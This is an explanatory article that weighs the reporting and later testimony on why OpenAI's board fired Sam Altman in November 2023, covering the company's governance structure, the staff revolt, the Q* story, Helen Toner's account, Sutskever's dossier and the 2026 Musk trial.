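# Beatrice Nolan's reporting on Sam Altman's firing and the governance of OpenAI

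## Beatrice Nolan and the five days at OpenAI

Beatrice Nolan is a technology journalist in London and a senior AI reporter at Fortune, the American business magazine. She regularly covers OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board of directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board. People still dispute why the board fired him and whether worry about the safety of the company's AI played any part. The episode has influenced most later reporting on who controls OpenAI.

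Nolan joined Business Insider, then called Insider, in January 2022 as a fellow on its careers desk. She became a technology reporter there, covering AI and the future of work from the UK, according to *Fortune hires Nolan to cover tech in London* (Roush, 2025), a trade notice of 14 January 2025. She now works on Fortune's AI team and focuses on the large AI companies, according to her current Fortune biography, *Beatrice Nolan*. She also co-writes the magazine's Eye on AI newsletter and co-hosts a weekly video programme with Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn.

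Other reporters covered the crisis for Fortune. The oldest articles the magazine lists under Nolan's name are from 14 and 15 January 2025, one about TikTok and the other about job cuts at Meta. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) was Fortune's first-day report, and the November 2023 listings in its *OpenAI* archive include pieces by David Meyer and Leo Schwartz. Nolan was still at Business Insider that month, but a colleague wrote the outlet's article on staff who risked their visas for Altman, *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023). Nolan's Fortune articles on OpenAI all came more than a year after the firing, so she wrote them with hindsight.

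### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a program that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, and its stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The founders and their backers pledged $1 billion. OpenAI says it received only about $130 million of that, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

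That was far too little for the computing power the work turned out to need, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* gives the cap as 100 times the original investment, so a backer who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The Economist adds that, under a later rule change, the cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025.

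The nonprofit's board governed the whole arrangement, and its duty was to the mission. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a company through which investors held stakes, opens by warning investors, in a box, that the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. It adds that the company "may never make a profit" and is under no obligation to do so. The directors also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. This decision was commercial as well as scientific, because Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point.

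Large technology companies usually give control to their founders rather than their boards. At Meta and Google, special voting shares leave the founders in charge of the company and its board, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2023). At OpenAI, neither the founders nor the investors had such shares, and Microsoft had no board seat despite having put in $13 billion. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that the directors could essentially make decisions unilaterally. But she said of the investors, "they have a lot to say because they provide the capital." Microsoft also provided computing resources, which it could in principle withhold.

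In November 2023 the board had six members. Three ran the company: Altman, Brockman (its president and the board's chairman) and Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were outsiders with no equity in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

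The board had been larger. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists eight directors for 2020 and shows that the former congressman Will Hurd and Toner joined in 2021, and that Holden Karnofsky, whose wife was helping to start the rival company Anthropic, resigned that autumn. Hurd, the investor Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left in 2023, and OpenAI did not replace them. Had they stayed, the board would have had nine members and a majority would have needed five votes. With six members, a majority needed four, which Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner (here called the 2023 board) had between them.

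The rules also let a majority act without warning. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes the nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016. They give each director two capacities. A director sits on the board, and is also a "member" of the corporation, and the directors are its only members. The difference is one of procedure:

- Acting as the board, directors need either a meeting, with 48 hours' notice to every director if it is a special one, or the written consent of all of them.
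- Acting as members, they can remove any director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent. They need no meeting and no prior notice, only as many signatures as would carry the vote if everyone attended.

Four of six members could therefore remove Altman and Brockman from the board in writing before either knew of it. The remaining four would then be the entire board and could replace the chief executive by unanimous written consent. OpenAI announced the result but not the procedure, so this is an interpretation of what the bylaws allowed. It also depends on whether the 2016 bylaws were still in force. Those bylaws limited the board to seven directors, and OpenAI had eight by 2019, so the members had presumably amended them at least once.

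### From the firing to Altman's return

Brockman gave the first account of how Altman was fired, in posts on X. In his account, relayed in an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), Altman joined a video meeting at noon on Friday 17 November with all the directors except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. A little later, Sutskever told Brockman on a separate call that he was off the board.

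OpenAI (2023) published its announcement the same day. The directors wrote that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with the board (the "candour statement") but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors expected Brockman to give up the chairmanship and stay on as president, but he quit within hours. Robison reported that Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% after the news.

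Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating with the board to get their jobs back, and investors also pressed for their return. Murati wanted to rehire them both, according to Bloomberg reporting that Confino relayed. On Sunday night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded overnight by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

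The offer meant that staff could carry out a threat to leave. On Monday 20 November employees sent the board a letter saying that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft. They said they would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. They suggested Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as the new directors.

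Counts of the signatures differ mainly because people kept signing. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 on Monday morning and more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725", which is consistent with the higher figure. The count of 747 is the most complete, but its sources are anonymous.

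The signatures are strong evidence that the directors had lost the staff's support, but poor evidence of whether their complaint about Altman was true. Some signatories took a real risk. Carter quoted two, the engineer Reiichiro Nakano and the head of applied research Boris Power, who stood to lose their US visas if they resigned. She also found that Microsoft's assurance of jobs for everyone was only verbal. Employees also had money at stake. Kyle Wiggers, in an article reposted alongside Carter's, noted that OpenAI had been discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, up from $29 billion, and that the firing had put the sale in jeopardy. Hardly anyone on the staff had heard the board's case in any detail, and the signatories complained of that in the letter.

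One of the signatures was Sutskever's. He had delivered the news to Altman on Friday. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) quotes his post from Monday: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He had signed a demand for his own resignation, though he did not say that he would leave the board. Staff had been pressing him all weekend to change sides, according to the Financial Times' sources. After his reversal, only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out, but as three of the four board members they could have gone on refusing. On Monday night they seemed ready to test whether employees would leave, while some of OpenAI's investors looked into suing them.

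The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Gordon (2023) published *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* at 1:51 on Wednesday morning, New York time, which is why most accounts, including DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023), date the return to the 22nd. Altman would return under a new board of three: Taylor as chairman, the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep a seat.

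The formalities took another week. In messages to staff on 29 November, Altman and Taylor confirmed that Sutskever was off the board, that Murati would return as chief technology officer and that Microsoft would have a non-voting board observer. They also promised an independent review of what had happened, which the new board later gave to the law firm WilmerHale. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Taylor was still chairman in October 2025, when *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced a new corporate structure that kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

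While the talks were still going on, Mathews (2023) argued in Fortune's Term Sheet newsletter that if the board took Altman back and resigned, it would prove his structure a failure, because it would show that OpenAI could not raise billions from a big technology company and stay free of that company's control. That seems about right as a description of who held power, though the legal design did hold. Investors had no vote, so they could not outvote the directors. Microsoft got its way by offering the staff jobs, and nothing in the bylaws could protect the board against that.

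### Original reporting and aggregation

Journalists wrote hundreds of articles about these five days from relatively little first-hand information. Some were original reporting, based on the reporter's own sources, documents or interviews, while others were aggregation, which mainly retells other outlets' reports or public statements. Both are legitimate, but readers often cannot tell them apart at a glance because their headlines and bylines look the same.

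Robison's first-day story appeared at 12:40 p.m. San Francisco time and, almost unavoidably that early, is mostly aggregation. It draws on OpenAI's announcement, posts on X, and items from Semafor and the Wall Street Journal. The Financial Times report on the revolt is mostly original reporting. Many articles mix the two, so their claims have to be sorted one by one. For example, Confino interviewed two New York University academics about the board's powers but took the account of the weekend's talks from Bloomberg.

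The mixing matters most when accounts disagree. Confino, crediting Axios, wrote that Nadella learned of the firing one minute before it became public. The Economist wrote, without giving a source, that he learned a few minutes before Altman did. If Brockman was right that Altman heard at noon, before the public announcement, then Confino's version implies that Altman learned before Nadella. More articles repeating either version would not help settle the question. It would be more useful to ask whoever first reported each version how they knew, but only Confino tells the reader where to look.

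Aggregation can still be good evidence of what somebody said in public. Sutskever's post, for example, reads the same in every outlet that quoted it. Original reporting has its own weakness, because people who talk to reporters during a negotiation usually want something from it, and readers can't judge what an unnamed source wants. Readers can therefore learn little about the strength of a claim from Nolan's byline alone. She adds to the evidence about OpenAI when she has interviewed someone or obtained a document, but a claim she repeats from another outlet's investigation is only as strong as that investigation.

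## What was said in the first weeks about why Altman was fired

### Nolan's articles of 20 November

Nolan wrote about the crisis for Business Insider on Monday 20 November 2023, the day Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. Her article, *Microsoft hires former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman after a weekend of chaos*, drew on posts on X by Nadella, Altman and Brockman, and credited The Verge with reporting that the weekend's talks had collapsed. She asked Microsoft for comment and had no immediate reply. The article aggregates other sources, and the only explanation it gives for the firing is the directors' own statement that they had lost confidence in Altman.

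Business Insider's *ChatGPT was Sam Altman's biggest achievement at OpenAI* (2023), an analysis from the same day, addresses that question. The Indian edition's copy has no personal byline, but a separate listing credits it to Nolan. She argued that ChatGPT's success had split the company between safety teams, who wanted to slow down, and product teams, who wanted to make the most of the attention. Altman and Brockman concentrated on selling the technology, while Sutskever worried more about the nonprofit's mission.

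Nearly all of this came from The Atlantic, whose reporters had interviewed current and former employees. Three people who were at OpenAI at the time told the magazine that the launches of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, and GPT-4, a more capable model, had worsened the tension. Nolan drew on the New York Times for the detail that Sutskever had set up a "Super Alignment" team in July to make sure future models would not harm humanity.

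According to the headline, ChatGPT "probably" triggered Altman's downfall, but Nolan wrote in the article that its success "may be partly to blame" and that the exact reason was still unclear. The article's more cautious wording is the more reliable of the two. Employees could describe a quarrel inside the company, which is a plausible motive for firing a chief executive, but Nolan reported nothing from them about what the four directors had discussed before they voted.

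### What the directors and executives told people

In their public explanation, the directors wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities. Their complaint was that they could not supervise a chief executive whose reports they could not rely on. The word "consistently" suggests a pattern, perhaps without any single serious lie.

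They left out almost everything a reader would need to judge the complaint. They named no subject, no date and no one Altman had misled, and they didn't say whether he had told them false things or only kept things from them. Fortune (2023) pointed out the lack of detail that afternoon. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covers a May 2024 interview in which Toner did give examples.

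On 19 November the directors told staff in a message that the decision to fire Altman was "not about any singular incident" and that he had "lost the trust of the board of directors". Sissi Cao quoted the message in an article reposted alongside Carter's. Cao also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's executives had pressed the directors for an explanation over the weekend and received little in response. According to Wiggers, the directors said they were staying quiet because of possible legal challenges.

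In a memo to staff on Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, put the firing down to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) published the memo, which ruled out malfeasance and anything to do with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Lightcap's job put him in a good position to know whether the company had a shortfall in its accounts or had suffered a data breach. But he had no seat on the board, and he knew its reasons only so far as the directors had shared them.

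Emmett Shear made a narrower denial on Sunday night, when he took over as interim chief executive. He wrote on X that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He added, in a line PC Gamer quoted, that he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models." PC Gamer read his remark about safety as an answer to rumours that Altman had covered up a data breach or a flaw in the software. That reading seems too narrow, since Shear wrote of a disagreement, which sounds more like a dispute over policy.

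Shear got his information from the directors, which makes his account more credible. But he had received the offer only that day, according to the post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), and the directors who explained the decision to him were also trying to recruit him. His plan for his first 30 days included an investigation into the events that led to Altman's exit, so he evidently thought there was more to find out.

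The two denials did not rule out safety as a reason for the firing, though many readers thought they did. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (21 November 2023) reported that no great recent leap in AI capability had prompted the decision. The directors felt, however, that their main job was to see that OpenAI developed ever more capable technology safely, and that they could not do this if they could not trust what Altman told them. On this account, the directors would have had a safety reason to care about Altman's honesty even if nobody had built anything dangerous and he and the board had not disagreed about any particular product.

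Lightcap and Shear's denials are compatible with that account, as is the board's statement that Altman's lack of candour hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. Fortune (2024) reported that the later WilmerHale review also attributed the firing to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety. People who disagree about whether the board fired Altman "over safety" are therefore often arguing about different claims. The early official statements are evidence against a specific safety incident or dispute, but only weak evidence against the idea that directors with a safety mission wanted a chief executive they could believe.

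Employees wanted examples, and Business Insider reported on 20 November, citing people familiar with the matter, that Sutskever had passed on two explanations to them. One was that Altman had given the same project to two people at OpenAI. The other was that he had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. Employees found these explanations unconvincing, and many kept calling the firing a coup.

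Managers sometimes give two people the same work, by accident or to see who does it better, and few boards would dismiss a chief executive for it. The example about conflicting opinions is closer to the board's statement about candour, because directors who compared notes would have found that Altman had told them different things, but it is still minor compared with the possible collapse of the company. If the directors were relying on a long pattern, as their message to staff implies, two isolated examples conveyed it poorly. Sutskever knew the board's reasons at first hand, but the outlet had his words only from people who had heard them or been told about them, and he publicly expressed regret over the decision the same day.

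### The speed of commercialisation

Reporters looked for a bigger cause, and most often settled on the speed at which Altman was turning research into products. Fortune (2023), in an explainer of 20 November, described a year of growing concern among Sutskever and his allies. It pointed to the company's first developer day, on 6 November, when Altman announced a tool that let outside developers build their own AI tools on OpenAI's models. Some executives, including Sutskever, were uncomfortable with the idea, according to CNN. Wiggers wrote that Altman had "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing the launch.

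Some of the evidence for this explanation was weak. Tsai (2023), a software developer whose blog collected early coverage, quoted a report on a staff meeting at which employees asked Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a coup. He told them it did not. Some employees took the question to imply that Sutskever may have thought Altman was commercialising the software too quickly. Because they inferred this from a question their colleagues had asked, it shows what people at OpenAI suspected within hours of the news but very little about what Sutskever believed.

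The New York Times, in an article republished in the Deccan Herald, described the firing as part of a longer rift between people who see AI as the greatest business opportunity in a generation and people who worry that moving too fast could be dangerous. It also reported that Sutskever had led the four directors. The rift was real and was built into OpenAI's structure, but Sutskever was the only one of the four who worked there. Reports of his irritation over developer day may help explain his vote, but not those of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

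Shear's claim that the board supported commercialisation also counts against this account, at least in its simple form. The directors had a motive to reassure him, since they needed a chief executive whom investors and staff would accept. Still, if they had fired Altman to stop the company selling its models, it would have been odd to hire someone who refused to take the job if that was their aim.

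Sources told the Wall Street Journal that Altman's outside projects were another concern. He was working on a consumer device with Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, and raising money for a company that would make AI chips. Cao, who relayed the report, did not specify what about the projects troubled the directors. They might have objected to the conflict of interest or to how much Altman had told them about it, and only the second objection would be about his candour.

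### Altman's dispute with Toner

The best-supported account concerned a policy paper that Toner had co-written while serving on OpenAI's board. *Decoding Intentions* criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in AI safety that ChatGPT's release may have set off. By contrast, it praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic for initially holding back its own chatbot, Claude, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

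Altman reprimanded Toner over her paper. The New York Times obtained an email about it, as The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* noted, and Futurism quoted part of the email. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," Altman wrote, and he complained that he and Toner were not "on the same page on the damage of all this". Toner defended the paper as academic work on policy, but people familiar with the matter said she told the board she wished she had phrased things better. Altman then asked whether she should leave the board, according to the Times' unnamed sources.

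The most damaging claim came from a source who told The New Yorker's Charles Duhigg that Altman had approached other directors about removing Toner and had misrepresented their views to one another. "He'd play them off against each other by lying about what other people thought," the source said, as quoted in The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023). The source added that such things "had been happening for years." The Week also reported that Sutskever had allegedly discussed removing Toner before he changed sides and joined the directors who fired Altman.

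If OpenAI's 2016 bylaws still applied, Altman needed four of the board's six members to remove a director. Toner would hardly have signed her own removal, so even with Brockman and Sutskever he would have been one vote short and would have needed D'Angelo or McCauley. He could have tried to persuade either of them by saying that the other already agreed. This is an interpretation, but it explains why what Altman said to individual directors could have mattered so much to them.

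The dispute also shows how safety and candour could overlap. It began when Toner publicly criticised how OpenAI had released a product, a safety issue. If the New Yorker's source was right, it became a reason to fire Altman because of what he told her colleagues. Both the candour statement and Shear's denial would then be accurate.

The two claims are not equally well supported, though. The email is documentary evidence that Altman was angry with Toner and thought she had done damage. The claim that he lied came from one unnamed person, who might have been a director or somebody close to one. A director could have known directly what Altman had told the others, but the directors who had just lost the fight also had an interest in publicizing their version.

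The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) called the New York Times article *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* the first reporting he had seen that offered "a glimmer of an explanation". According to his summary, the directors had been quarrelling for more than a year, including over who should replace members who had left. The Times also reported, citing three people, that a senior scientist and other researchers had earlier gone to the board to try to push Altman out. When they failed, they left, and the scientist founded Anthropic in 2021. If this is right, an earlier board had already heard complaints about Altman and kept him.

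Toner spoke in December, after she had lost her seat. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, she said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her, which she regarded as an intimidation tactic. First-hand accounts from named people were rare in these weeks, but hers concerns what happened after the vote, not the reasons for it.

### The letter about Q*

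On 22 November, after Altman had been reinstated, Reuters published an explanation for his firing. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". Given a great deal of computing power, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems at grade-school level. This made some researchers optimistic, because a mathematical problem usually has one right answer, and a program that finds it reliably may be reasoning and not just predicting likely words.

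The reporters were fairly careful. They presented the letter as one of several grievances, which also included commercialising advances before understanding the consequences. They had not seen the letter, the people who wrote it did not respond to them, and they could not verify what Q* could do. But they ended by quoting Altman's remark at a summit that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed "the veil of ignorance back", and noting that the board fired him a day later. The timing is suggestive, but he was promoting his company to world leaders and could well have said the same in any other month.

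OpenAI disputed the story at once. According to The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), Reuters had reported that Murati told employees the letter "precipitated the board's actions". Spokesperson Lindsey Held Bolton rejected this and said Murati had only told staff what the media reports were about. Reprints of the Reuters story have milder wording, saying that OpenAI acknowledged the project and a letter in an internal message after Reuters had contacted the company.

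Reuters asked OpenAI about a letter, Murati warned staff that stories about a letter were coming, and a source then told Reuters that she had acknowledged one. That sequence weakens her message as corroboration because, if the spokesperson was right, she was partly responding to the reporters' own question. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter, so the letter could have played no role in the firing.

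The existence of Q* is better supported, because The Information, a technology news site, also reported on the project, though not on the letter. The link to the firing depends on Reuters' two sources, and The Verge's source and Axios' earlier account of the board's thinking both contradict it. Only a director could say whether the letter arrived and whether it mattered, and no named person in these reports claimed to speak for the board. Republication added no evidence and confused the timeline. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran the Reuters story under a subheading that placed the employees' warning after Altman's removal, although the first sentence placed the letter before it.

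### The complaints from senior staff

In December, Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post that senior employees had described Altman to the board as psychologically abusive and had blamed him for delays at the company. Their complaints were "a major factor" in the decision to fire him, according to the Post. A bibliography by the essayist Gwern lists the article with its full headline and subheading.

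The complaints do not contradict the staff letter, though the two are hard to reconcile because nearly every employee had signed it. A handful of senior people can have a very different experience of a chief executive from the hundreds below them, and some employees may have signed because they wanted the company to survive. The complaints also differ from most of the causes Lightcap had ruled out, since a manager can treat colleagues badly without any failing in the company's finances or security. They fit the directors' message that no single incident had led to the firing.

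Senior employees could speak with authority about how Altman had treated them, but only someone who knew the directors' reasoning could say whether those complaints mattered more to the board than the dispute over Toner. Sutskever, who was both a director and a senior employee, was best placed to say, but he did not publicly explain his reasons that year. Business Insider's reporting on him came from Nolan's colleague Kali Hays and others, whose sources inside OpenAI said he had become "invisible" at the company.

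## What later testimony and documents showed

By the end of 2023 the public knew that the directors had lost trust in Altman, but had seen few examples of why. More emerged over the next two and a half years, through a law firm's review, an interview with Toner, a book, a magazine investigation and a trial. This evidence bears on three claims about safety that people often run together:

- **A particular safety dispute caused the firing.** If so, the directors voted as they did because they disagreed with Altman about a specific product or danger.
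- **Altman's lack of candour made it impossible for the board to oversee safety.** If so, the directors fired him because they couldn't rely on what he told them about it, whatever they thought of any one product.
- **Safety played no part.** If so, the directors would have fired him for the same conduct at a company that made something harmless.

### The WilmerHale review

The main support for the claim that safety played no part in the firing is the WilmerHale review, whose findings OpenAI summarised on 8 March 2024. The firm's lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and examined 30,000 documents (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). They concluded that the board fired Altman because trust had broken down. According to the summary, the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from concerns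 about the pace of development. The latter finding counts against the theory that the directors wanted to slow Altman's commercial plans.

The summary is strong evidence against a particular safety dispute as the cause of the firing. It is much weaker evidence about candour because, as Gerut noted, it did not explain what caused the loss of trust. A director who no longer believed Altman's reports about safety checks would fit the summary as well as one who no longer believed his reports about staffing.

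The lawyers also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", though the board had broad discretion to fire him. This means that the directors were not obliged to fire him. Gerut went further and read it as a finding that they should not have done so. The summary did criticise the directors' handling of the firing, because they had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company and had given Altman no chance to respond to their concerns.

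Outsiders cannot check any of this against the evidence. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale's inquiry had produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that directors who joined later had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. The fullest official account is therefore the summary OpenAI published on the day it announced Altman's return to the board.

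### Toner's account

In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. Her main examples were that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

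The ChatGPT example is the best known but not the most serious. OpenAI released the chatbot as a research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular, so Altman may not have thought it needed the board's attention. The startup fund example concerns a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI said in early 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly and had always meant this to be temporary. Only the example about safety processes directly connects Altman's candour with the board's ability to oversee safety.

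Toner also explained why the directors had waited so long. She said Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, Hetzner reported, but after years of this all four directors concluded that they could not believe him. She said he lied to other directors to get her off the board after her paper came out, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. If she is right, the quarrel over the paper worsened a conflict that had already begun. Her account also provided a named source for an accusation that The New Yorker had earlier attributed to an anonymous one, though she was the person Altman was allegedly trying to remove.

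She denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, which is further evidence against the Q* story. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and given the directors screenshots as evidence. That supports the Washington Post's earlier report of complaints from senior staff.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. In a statement to the podcast, Taylor replied that the WilmerHale review had found the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security. Toner had not claimed that it was. She had said that the directors could not believe Altman, and the review itself had found a breakdown in trust.

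### Three enhancements to GPT-4

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety committee that reviewed new models before release. According to Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's 2025 biography *The Optimist*, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was then preparing. Toner asked for the documents, which showed that the committee had approved only one.

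IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar account from The New Yorker's investigation. This account may not be independent of the first, since both could come from Toner or someone she told.

The case shows how a board can lose its ability to oversee safety without disagreeing about any risk. The directors relied on the committee to check models and on Altman to tell them the result. If he told them that the committee had approved something when it had not, they would have had no reason to question him, and the check would have failed unnoticed. Toner caught the error because she asked for proof, but part-time directors cannot do that for every statement a chief executive makes.

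The case is good evidence that the board had trouble overseeing safety. It does not show that the two unapproved enhancements were dangerous, or that Altman knew his statement was false, since he could have confused a review in progress with a finished one. It also provides almost no evidence that a safety dispute led to the vote, because it happened about a year before the firing, too early to have triggered it.

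### The Sutskever dossier

Sutskever set out his complaints for the other directors in autumn 2023 in a dossier of about 70 pages. It contained internal messages, documents and photos that he and others had compiled at the board's request. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors, including facts about safety. Farrow and Marantz described the dossier in an April 2026 article, which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

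Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the New Yorker also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. The memos may show that colleagues had distrusted Altman for years. They are weaker evidence of why the board fired him in 2023, because Amodei had left almost three years earlier.

Sutskever had already described the dossier under oath on 1 October 2025, in a lawsuit Elon Musk brought against OpenAI. A user of the forum LessWrong posted the testimony as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever said his memo about Altman was 52 pages long and that he had written another about Brockman, which may account for the New Yorker's higher page count. On the first page of the Altman memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he testified that he had thought the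 appropriate action was "termination". He sent the memo to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the directors' discussions.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The departures of directors in 2023 gave him that opening. His opposition is therefore unlikely to have begun with any event of autumn 2023, whether OpenAI's developer day, Q* or Altman's treatment of Toner. Although he voted with Toner, he was not defending her. He thought her paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member and had at one point supported removing her.

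Much of the dossier discussed in the deposition concerned management. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. A board could object to this conduct at any company, so these complaints are the best evidence for the claim that safety played no part in the firing.

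One section did concern a safety check. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought about the "DSB", the company's deployment safety board. At issue was whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, needed the board's review. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati for this and had never spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had been reviewed, or whether Altman had wanted it to be. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

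Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati. He also repeated her claim that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Lightcap, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Sutskever's memo suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he did not know whether they had done so and did not remember discussing it with them. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

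These admissions weaken the dossier as proof of what Altman did, but not as evidence of why the directors fired him, since they could have believed a false or exaggerated accusation and acted on it. Murati later gave firsthand testimony about the accusation concerning the safety review. According to Futurism, she said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no".

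Her testimony is better evidence than Sutskever's because she was describing a conversation she took part in. But the alleged lie was to an executive, not to the directors, so it differs from the one about the three enhancements. Both witnesses had founded AI companies that could compete with OpenAI, but Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, which gave him some reason not to damage it.

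### Testimony at the trial

Musk's 2024 lawsuit accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. It went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The witnesses were therefore answering questions designed to help one side, but unlike the anonymous sources of 2023, they were under oath.

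Toner testified by video that the firing had "no one single cause". The directors had spoken of a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and "his resistance of board oversight", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). She said one starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. Her testimony is direct evidence from a director against the claim that one safety dispute caused the firing. Murati similarly complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

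McCauley made the connection to safety more explicit. She described a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. According to Piedmont Exedra, she also testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Her testimony is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety played no part. Axios had reported much the same reasoning on 21 November 2023, while the directors were still negotiating, so she did not invent it for the trial.

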